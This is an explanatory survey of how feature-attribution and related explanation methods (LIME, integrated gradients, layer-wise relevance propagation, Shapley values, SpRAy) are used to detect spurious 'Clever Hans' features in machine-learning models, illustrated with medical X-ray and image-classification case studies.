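# Explanation methods and the detection of spurious features in learned decision models

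## Spurious features and the kinds of explanation

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin who appeared, in the early 1900s, to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. Machine learning researchers use his name for models that give right answers for reasons unrelated to the question. Catching such models before they do harm is one of the main proposed uses of explanation methods, which are techniques for explaining why a model produced a given output.

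Hans's owner, a Mr von Osten, was probably not a fraud. Hans answered strangers when von Osten was away, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, watched the horse at work and reported no tricks. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that explained the horse's answers. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew it and in 8% of the 49 in which nobody present did. When Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he certainly could not.

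So the horse needed to see something, and Pfungst found out what it was by watching the questioners. A person who had just given Hans a problem leaned forward slightly to look at his hoof, then jerked their head up a little when the count reached the right number. Hans started tapping when the person leaned forward and stopped when their head moved up. Once Pfungst knew this, he could produce any answer he liked. He told the horse to tap 13, stayed bent until the count reached 20, and got 20. Nobody had guessed the cue in advance. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who led the inquiry, had expected some kind of whisper, and even spectators who later learned what to look for said they could see no signal.

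A *learned decision model* is a computer model that is fitted to past examples and whose output is, or strongly shapes, a decision such as a diagnosis, a loan refusal or a hiring choice. The examples, called *training data*, each pair an input, such as an X-ray, with the right answer. The fitting procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match these answers as closely as possible. It doesn't specify how the model should reach them, much as von Osten gave Hans bits of carrot for a correct count however Hans arrived at it. *Deployment* is the setting in which people then use the model, and its data may differ from the training data.

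A *spurious feature* is an input feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the answer, so it stops being predictive in deployment. Researchers also call these features shortcuts, artefacts or confounders, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, complain that the research communities using the different terms mostly cite their own members. A model that gives right answers by relying on a spurious feature is a *Clever Hans predictor*. One well-known example labelled photographs as horses because of a copyright tag in the corner.

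### A tag on an X-ray

Suppose a hospital collects X-rays from 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. For some administrative reason, 95 of the sick patients' images carry a hospital tag, but only 5 of the healthy patients' do. The images also show a faint but true sign of the disease. Classifying patients by this sign gives the right answer for 80 of the sick and 80 of the healthy. One model uses only the tag, and another uses only the sign.

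Developers usually judge a model by a *held-out test*, which measures accuracy on examples set aside from the same collection as the training data. The tag model calls every tagged patient sick and every untagged patient healthy, so it correctly classifies 95 of 100 sick patients and 95 of 100 healthy ones, or 190 in 200. Both models then move to a second hospital, which also has equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, but where the tag is unrelated to disease. If 30% of the sick and 30% of the healthy have a tag there, the tag model correctly classifies 30 of 100 sick patients and 70 of 100 healthy ones, or 100 in 200. Any other share of tags gives the same total.

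| | Held-out test, first hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Model using only the tag | 95% | 50% |
| Model using only the sign | 80% | 80% |

A developer who chooses by held-out score picks the model that does no better than a coin toss at the second hospital. The score correctly estimates how the model will do on further patients from the first hospital, because the X-rays set aside for testing carry tags in the same proportions as the training X-rays. Collecting 200,000 images from that hospital instead of 200 would only make the 95% estimate more precise. Delzer and Bender describe this situation as ordinary, since test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data and so overstate how well a model will do elsewhere.

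A model with access to both features may ignore the sign. A tag is 19 times as common among the sick as among the healthy (95 against 5), while a positive sign is only 4 times as common (80 against 20). If the two features err independently, the odds are 19 to 4 that a patient with a tag but no sign is sick, and the same that a patient with a sign but no tag is healthy. The rule that makes the fewest errors on the training data therefore follows the tag whenever the two disagree, so the sign never changes a diagnosis.

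This fits the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, in which Steinmann and colleagues (2024) report that models tend to pick up a spurious feature when the relevant features are noisier, as the faint sign is here, or when the spurious one is easier to learn. They also note cases where a model relied on a spurious feature that was no easier to learn, so ease of learning cannot be the whole explanation.

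The tag model's weakness is also visible at the first hospital. Ten of the 200 patients have a misleading tag status: five are sick without a tag and five are healthy with one. The tag model gets all ten wrong, and the sign model should get about eight of them right. But these ten are only 5% of the patients, so they have little effect on average accuracy. This is why some researchers report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever subgroup the model handles worst. To compute it here, a developer would have to sort the patients by tag, which means they would already have to suspect the tag.

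The example is simplified, but it is close to real cases. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection at three American hospitals. Technicians at each hospital placed a small metal token in a slightly different spot at the edge of the image, and pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals. The model based its predictions partly on the token.

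### What makes a feature spurious

Nothing in the first hospital's 200 images shows that the tag is the wrong feature to use, and by the only measure they offer, it is the better one. If the tag marked a ward to which doctors send patients they already suspect of having the disease, it would carry some real clinical information, though none about the lungs in the picture, and might still predict the disease at any hospital with a similar ward. Someone has to ask the radiographers what the tag marks. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) state that this judgement takes expertise in the subject. Their opening example is an engineer unknowingly given an arthritis detector that relies on a hospital tag.

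Steinmann and colleagues build this dependence into a formal definition. Each task has a set of relevant features, which solve it in the intended way. Any correlation between the answer and an input feature outside that set is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their running example is sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is spurious if the aim is to classify the bird by its own characteristics, but if the aim is to classify by habitat, the water is relevant and the bird's shape is spurious.

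They also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. The correlation between waterbirds and watery backgrounds comes from the world, because waterbirds do spend more time on water. If a photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, that correlation comes from how the pictures were collected. The signature is likely to lose all its predictive value on pictures from another source, whereas the background will still predict most birds correctly but fail on a duck in a field.

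Definitions of a spurious feature differ. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that does not reflect causation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye et al., 2024) builds on this and defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the class. Steinmann and colleagues object that this leaves out features that match the answer perfectly in a given dataset, which can be as spurious as any other. The objection seems right, since a tag on every sick patient and no healthy one would mislead a model more than a tag on 95% of sick patients.

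In practice, researchers seldom use the causal test. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found a causal definition in 12. Far more often, papers objected that a correlation does not hold on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80) or is not what a human would use (53), and many made more than one of these objections. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". This goes a little too far, because once people have chosen the task and the place of deployment, anyone can check whether the tag still predicts disease at the second hospital. A correlation can also be dependable without being causal. In Bell and Wang's example, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the moon, so a model could forecast one from the other reasonably well as long as the moon's orbit does not change.

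The papers that object to harm often describe a fault other than spuriousness. Online abuse falls disproportionately on certain minorities, so a mention of such a group predicts that a message is abusive, and Bell and Wang accept that this is a stable fact. A filter that relies on it will still block harmless messages in which people use words such as "gay" or "lesbian" about themselves. Using the feature is unfair or, in decisions about jobs or credit, may be unlawful, even though it predicts reliably, whereas a spurious feature is objectionable because it stops predicting. The two faults can occur together, but detecting them requires different evidence. Testing the model at a second site might well expose the hospital tag, but it would not reveal a problem with a feature that is equally predictive and equally unfair at both sites.

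### Kinds of explanation

Most explanation methods are *post hoc*, meaning that a method separate from the model explains a decision after training. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the common ones to three questions: which feature of the input mattered most to the output, which training example mattered most, and what is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output.

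A *feature attribution* gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. For an X-ray, these numbers form a heatmap, and if the method works, the tag model's heatmap should be brightest over the tag. A *training-point ranking* lists the training examples that most influenced a decision. For a tagged patient, these might be other tagged X-rays. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. For example, the model would have called this patient healthy if the tag had been absent.

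*Concept methods* work at a coarser level. They measure how much a concept, such as stripes, influences the output. A person has to name the concept and illustrate it with examples first, so these methods can test for a hospital tag only if someone has thought of it.

An *interpretable model*, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted factors, needs no separate explanation method because it is simple enough for a person to read its reasons directly from it. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can write out reasons for its answer in ordinary prose when a user asks. But it generates that prose in the same way as any other text, and the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the answer.

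That last worry applies to every post hoc explanation. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computed. Hans's owner, von Osten, gave an explanation that was sincere but unfaithful. He believed that the horse heard the questions, even those the questioner only said in his head, and this theory predicted the results of his own tests. Hans made no mistakes in 28 trials in which sound could supposedly reach him, but got 95% of the answers wrong in 20 trials in which von Osten had blocked the sound. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans answered correctly with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst did not ask the question at all, even in his head.

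### The developer and the affected person

People want explanations for different purposes, two of which recur in the debate. The *developer* wants to find faults in the model. The *affected person*, whom the model helps to make a decision about, wants to understand that decision and perhaps challenge it. *Contestability* is that person's ability to show that a decision is wrong and have it reversed. In some places, the law requires decision-makers to supply an explanation. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, points out that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post hoc account automatically meets the recipient's needs.

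Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at some thirty organisations and found that engineers debugging their own models were the main users of explanations. Of the eight deployed uses they tabulate, five served engineers, three served staff such as loan officers and content moderators, and none served applicants or patients. One reason was that an explanation may reflect a spurious correlation and so clash with what experts in the field believe. Organisations found such clashes useful for engineers but were reluctant to show them to customers, so outsiders were unlikely to see the explanations most likely to expose a fault. The interviews are several years old, and practice may have changed since.

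Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, match methods to audiences accordingly. They assign feature attributions to developers and auditors, who have the technical knowledge to interpret them. They assign counterfactual explanations to people affected by the decisions, among others, because a counterfactual connects an outcome to something that could have been different. They illustrate this design proposal with an imagined case, which does not establish that either audience finds what it is looking for.

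Developers also have more access to the model than the people affected by its decisions. A developer can run the model on thousands of inputs, alter them, and look for a pattern, while an affected person has only one decision and whatever the decision-maker chooses or is obliged to disclose. *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (2025) adds that the person's lawyer may also be unable to audit the system or interpret the raw results of an audit.

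At the first hospital, the tag model correctly diagnoses 190 of the 200 patients, who have nothing to contest. The five sick patients without a tag go home untreated. Any of these five could get a second opinion and overturn the diagnosis without learning about the tag, while a developer might discover the tag from the X-rays of patients the model diagnosed correctly.

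## The case for feature attribution

Feature attribution can reveal a spurious feature even when the model's diagnosis is correct. On a held-out test, every patient the tag model diagnosed correctly counts in its favour, but a faithful attribution for any of the 95 tagged sick patients would highlight the tag. The developer would not need X-rays from a second hospital. Nobody would need to suspect the tag beforehand either, because these methods score every part of the image.

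In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made an early version of this argument. They cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers happened to predict the answer. They argue that this would be very hard to spot from the raw data and the predictions, whereas an explanation would list the ID number among the reasons for a prediction.

The argument works only if the attributions are faithful and somebody recognises the highlighted feature as irrelevant. People can recognise this only if they know enough about the subject, such as X-rays or wolves. Faithfulness depends on how the method calculates attributions, and four widely used methods do this differently.

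### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is Ribeiro and colleagues' method. It requires only the ability to run the model on new inputs, not access to its internals. Even a complicated model may behave simply for inputs close to the one being explained, so LIME approximates it there with a simple model. For an X-ray, the steps are as follows.

1. Divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
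2. Make several thousand copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs by adding up one number for each visible patch, with the heavily weighted copies counting most.

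The numbers in the linear model are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the original model and the sum runs over the altered copies z. The weight π(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), in which D is the distance between the copy and the original image x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to cap the number of patches, often at ten, so that a person could take in the result.

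Suppose the hospital tag fills exactly one patch. The tag model outputs 1 (sick) for every copy in which the tag is visible and 0 (healthy) for every copy in which it is greyed out. A linear model that gives the tag patch a weight of 1 and all other patches a weight of 0 matches these outputs perfectly, so the explanation consists of the tag alone.

To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on models simple enough for them to know which words each prediction used. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. They also note that no selection of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the model relies on a tint that covers the whole picture.

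### Gradients and integrated gradients

Someone with access to a neural network's internals can get attributions faster from its *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. But a pixel can determine the output and still have a gradient of zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input x. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is zero because a slight change in x doesn't affect the output, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. Similarly, if a model already puts the probability that a tagged patient is sick at 1, fading the tag slightly may not change its output.

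Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, compares the input with a *baseline* that contains no information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in that pixel:

attribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so it averages ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called *completeness*. In practice, a computer approximates the integral by summing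 the gradients at 20 to 300 points.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived integrated gradients from axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would distinguish a faulty explanation from a faulty model. If a heatmap highlights the tag, either the model relies on the tag or the method is wrong, and the heatmap looks the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the one that uses a straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that other sets of axioms single the method out within a class of attribution methods.

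The axioms leave the choice of baseline open, but that choice affects the attributions. If a pixel has the same value in the input as in the baseline, then xᵢ − bᵢ is zero and so is its attribution, however the model uses that pixel. With a black baseline, the heatmap would show nothing in a black corner of an X-ray, even if the model relied on that corner.

Integrated gradients has found faults that nobody planted. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical attributions to several atoms bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to a design flaw that made the network treat many such atoms alike.

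### Layer-wise relevance propagation

A neural network computes its output in layers of units called neurons, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed working backwards through these layers. The method starts with the final score and calls it the output neuron's *relevance*. Each neuron k then divides its relevance R(k) among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. The share that neuron i receives from neuron k is

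R(i←k) = R(k) × a(i)w(i,k) / Σ a(h)w(h,k)

where a(i) is the strength of neuron i's signal, w(i,k) is the weight of its connection to k, and the sum runs over all the neurons h that feed k. A neuron's own relevance is the total of the shares it receives. The process ends at the pixels.

For example, suppose a network gives an X-ray a score of 10 for "sick", and two neurons, A and B, have relevances of 8 and 2 because they contributed those amounts to the score. If A got three quarters of its input from the tag and a quarter from the lungs, it passes a relevance of 6 to the tag and 2 to the lungs. If B got all its input from the lungs, it passes its full relevance of 2 to them. The tag ends up with 6 and the lungs with 4, and the total is 10 at every layer.

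An explanation can conserve the total and still not be sensible. Bach and colleagues give a rule that conserves it but assigns every pixel the same sign as the final score, so no pixel can count as evidence against the decision. They therefore define layer-wise relevance propagation as a set of constraints, which more than one rule can satisfy. The formula above also fails when positive and negative contributions cancel, because the denominator becomes zero. The usual fix is to add a constant to the denominator, but some relevance is then lost as it passes down through the layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies this fix to images of tissue.

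Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method can give different attributions for two networks whose outputs agree on every input. A defender could reply that the networks calculate those outputs differently, and that an explanation should reflect the calculation. For finding spurious features, the objection seems stronger than the reply, because two networks with identical outputs will make identical mistakes at the second hospital, so an audit should reach the same verdict on both.

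### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to a model, it adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the output when it joins, and averages over every order in which they could have joined. For a feature i out of n,

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with a feature missing. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, therefore take v(S) to be the model's average output over all inputs that share the known values. They call the resulting attributions SHAP values.

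To illustrate the calculation with two features, suppose a model at the first hospital uses the tag and the faint sign of disease to output the probability that a patient is sick. Half the patients are sick, so the model's average output is 50% when neither feature is known. Among patients with a tag, 95 in 100 are sick (odds of 19 to 1), and among patients with the sign, 80 in 100 are (4 to 1). If the two features err independently, the odds that a patient with both is sick are 19 × 4 = 76 to 1, a probability of 98.7%.

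| What is known about the patient | Model's average output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Tag only | 95% |
| Sign only | 80% |
| Tag and sign | 98.7% |

Two features can join in two orders, and the formula gives each order a weight of ½. If the tag joins first, it raises the output from 50% to 95%, a gain of 45 points. If it joins after the sign, it raises the output from 80% to 98.7%, a gain of 18.7 points. The tag's Shapley value is the average, 31.85 points. The sign adds 30 points if it joins first and 3.7 if it joins second, so its value is 16.85. The two values sum to 48.7 points, the difference between 50% and 98.7%. A developer who sees that a hospital tag contributed almost twice as much to a diagnosis as the sign of disease has good reason to investigate it.

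Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given way of representing missing features, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions at once. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. They also show that LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation belong to the same family of methods, which explain an output as a sum of contributions. LIME's procedure yields Shapley values with a particular choice of weights and no penalty for complexity, but not with the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues chose.

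Computing the values exactly would take too long for an image of even 100 by 100 pixels. Its 10,000 features could join in too many orders to try them all, so programs estimate the values from a sample of orders.

Well-founded methods can also disagree. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a model outputs the smaller of two numbers. The input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because the first number stays smaller along the straight path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number ½, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective". It could still affect an audit, since a spurious feature that works only in combination with another might get half the credit from one method and none from the other.

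### Huskies, wolves and newsgroups

In the best-known demonstration that attributions help people find a fault, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

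The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were correct. The classifier had mistaken a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had contributed to each answer, and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student had named snow or the background as a feature the classifier might be using.

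| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The effect is large, but the test was easy. Ribeiro and colleagues had planted the fault, snow is easy to see in a photograph, and 12 students had named it before they saw any explanation. No comparison group looked again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think. And because nobody judged a sound classifier, the experiment cannot show whether explanations reduce trust only when the classifier is faulty. Adebayo and colleagues later ran controlled tests with features that users had no reason to suspect.

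A less famous experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence, because the fault was already in the data. The 20 Newsgroups dataset contains messages from online discussion groups, and a standard exercise is to separate those about atheism from those about Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier for this task that reached 94.0% accuracy on a held-out test. LIME's explanation for one message highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

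To measure how much the misleading words had hurt the classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject. The classifier labeled 57.3% of them correctly. A second version, trained after they had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the held-out test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). A developer choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the wrong version. In their view, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not work elsewhere.

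They then recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. When the workers saw both classifiers' explanations for a few messages side by side, they were good at picking the classifier that did better on the web pages. They could also do this with a cruder method that deletes words until the answer changes, so the benefit was not specific to LIME, although LIME gave better results. In another experiment, workers marked words they thought the bad classifier should ignore. After three rounds of deleting those words and retraining, the classifier did much better on the web pages. Each worker took less than four minutes per round on average.

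Text suits feature attribution because a highlighted word already names a feature. When a patch of an X-ray is highlighted, someone still has to identify what about the patch matters.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams announced neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected the training data. Many teams had taken all their COVID-19 images from one set of sources and all their negative images from another. Any systematic difference between the sources, even the typeface of a label, would then predict the disease perfectly.

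DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset by combining 408 positive X-rays, gathered from scientific publications and websites, with 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. They built a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, expecting fewer spurious differences because all the images came from one region. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

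They measured accuracy by the *AUC*, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen infected patient than to a randomly chosen uninfected one. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. The figures come from DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which reprints the study.

| Training data | AUC on held-out X-rays from the same sources | AUC on the other dataset |
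|---|---|---|
| Publications, websites and an American hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Hospitals around Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network's advantage over chance fell by about half, from 0.49 to 0.26, when it was tested on images from outside its own sources. The Spanish network did no better, so drawing images from one region had not solved the problem. DeGrave and colleagues tried nine other network designs and found the same drop. It also persisted when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them, so different standards for a positive case are unlikely to explain it.

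To find out what the networks were using instead, they made heatmaps with *expected gradients*, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case COVID-negative X-rays rather than one black image. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted *laterality markers* (letters or tokens that show which side of the body is which) and the arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the images from publications. They also highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19. In one positive X-ray the bottom corners were brightest, and in another only the diaphragm was bright.

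A bright area on a map does not prove that the network relies on it, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the suspected features directly. Theorists have since proved limits on what attributions can establish. When the team swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive patient. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

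The test on other hospitals' images had already shown that something was wrong, and the heatmaps identified the features responsible, which a developer needs to know to fix the data. DeGrave and colleagues also argue that explanations can catch faults that testing at a second hospital would miss. Both of their datasets had similar differences in how patients were positioned, and networks could recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, almost as well in one dataset as in the other. A network relying on such cues would keep some of its accuracy at the second hospital but lose it at a third. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of disease.

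The X-rays also contained spurious features that have no location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that are each built to respond to one kind of shortcut. In COVIDx, a public dataset of the kind DeGrave and colleagues criticised, positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast, which a model could exploit. Three datasets curated by medical professionals showed no such difference. Sharpness, like the sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example, is a property of the whole image, so a heatmap cannot show it in any one place.

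### From research models to models in use

The husky classifier never had a practical use, and the COVID-19 networks were reconstructions of published ones. COVID-Net, one of the designs that DeGrave and colleagues retrained, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether doctors used it for patients or only for research (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). Most COVID-19 diagnoses relied on laboratory tests anyway. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review that found a lack of clinically viable imaging models a year into the pandemic, and gives shortcut learning as a major reason. The two studies are therefore better evidence that attributions can expose a spurious feature than that they routinely do so in products.

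A skin-cancer system approved for sale in Europe relied partly on the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. DeGrave recounts that the investigators found this by comparing the system's outputs before and after they applied the ink, not from a heatmap.

Part of the problem may be how developers use the methods. Several teams that built COVID-19 detectors had published heatmaps, but only one to three each, which DeGrave considers too few to reveal an error. His co-author Joseph Janizek told the Allen School that a model may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that its problems become clear only across many. Even with many X-rays, the maps may be unstable. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends found that attributions for networks that read electrocardiograms varied widely between methods, between tasks and between networks trained from different starting points. Arends recommends treating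 attributions as exploratory tools. DeGrave and colleagues did roughly that, using the maps to identify the laterality markers as a possible influence and the swaps to confirm it.

Recent work tries to replace inspecting single heatmaps with measuring patterns across a whole dataset, for example by clustering the maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) introduces a research method called OSCAR. It divides every image into the same regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution, and compares the rankings for the audited model, a model trained on balanced data, and a model trained to predict the suspected attribute itself, such as the patient's sex. Regions that rank high for the audited model and the attribute model, but not for the balanced model, are candidate shortcuts.

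OSCAR needs someone to name the attribute first, so it loses part of the original appeal of heatmaps. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) raises the further difficulty that adding up attributions across a dataset assumes the shortcut contributes in the same place in every image. A hospital tag that is always in the top left corner would stand out in the average, but one that technicians put wherever there was room might barely show, even though it would be bright in each separate heatmap.

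## The case for auditing explanations in bulk and repairing the model

A heatmap describes a single decision, and a model may use different strategies for different inputs. The horse classifier, for example, relied on a copyright tag that appeared in only about a fifth of the horse photographs, so a developer who inspected three of them at random would have had a 51% chance of seeing no tag. If a spurious feature appears in 1% of images, a developer has to inspect about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

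Some researchers therefore want developers to compute explanations for a whole dataset and have a computer sort them into groups. If a model uses only a few strategies, the explanations should fall into a few groups, and a person can inspect each one. They have also developed ways to remove a bad strategy from a trained model, so developers who find one don't necessarily have to start again.

### The horse photographs

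Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, compared a neural network with a model that used an older technique. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs in 20 categories, and both had excellent test accuracy. But when the researchers applied layer-wise relevance propagation to horse photographs, the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the other model's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the picture's source. The collection has 9,963 images, and nobody had noticed that the tags appeared mainly on horse photographs.

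The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures. The older model could no longer recognise a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari that the older model had correctly labelled a car, the model labelled the photograph a horse.

They had found the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which takes too long for a large dataset. Their method for analyzing heatmaps in bulk is called *Spectral Relevance Analysis* (SpRAy).

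1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as every horse photograph.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size, which makes them faster to compare.
3. Measure how similar the heatmaps are to one another and cluster them.
4. Show a person the clusters, so that they can judge whether each strategy is a valid one.

In the version that Delzer and Bender describe, the similarity of two heatmaps h(i) and h(j) is

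s(i,j) = exp(−‖h(i) − h(j)‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for very different ones. The setting σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. The method keeps only each heatmap's links to its nearest neighbours and sets the other similarities to zero. It then computes the eigenvalues of the matrix I − D⁻¹S, where S holds the similarities, D holds each heatmap's total similarity to the others, and I is the identity matrix. If the heatmaps formed four groups with no links between them, exactly four eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the first few eigenvalues are merely small, and a jump to the next one suggests how many groups there are. The corresponding eigenvectors give every heatmap a short list of coordinates that places members of the same group close together.

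SpRAy found four strategies in the older model's horse heatmaps. The model relied on a horse and rider, on hurdles and other riding equipment, on a tag in an upright picture, or on a tag in a wide one. The tag probably formed two clusters because its position changes when pictures of different shapes are resized to match.

SpRAy also found a spurious feature that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. This finding is better evidence for sorting explanations in bulk than the horse tag, which individual heatmaps had already revealed.

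SpRAy can also group features that have no fixed place in the image by clustering attributions for a deeper layer of the network instead of pixel heatmaps. Separate channels in a deeper layer often respond to separate features. Delzer and Bender point out that this approach can distinguish reliance on texture from reliance on a colour cast, even though both cover the whole picture.

### Newer ways of grouping explanations

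Someone still has to work out what the members of a cluster have in common. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) automate this step for sound. Their method masks tenths of a second in a clip to find which moments the classifier relied on, then silences everything except the most important 10%. Six audio-language models each describe the remaining sound in text. For each of the six, a language model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per category into five recurring concepts. The method keeps a concept if it appears in the results for at least three of the six models.

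To test the method, they trained five classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with another sound, such as applause with laughter. Four did significantly worse on clips without the accompanying sound, so they had learned to rely on it. For three of these, the method named the sound: laughter for applause, male speech for cars and speaking for liquids. For the fourth, which relied on wind to detect birds, the method gave only "continuous sound", which a person could identify as wind by listening to the clips. The fifth classifier had not learned to use its accompanying sound, a clock, and the method did not report one.

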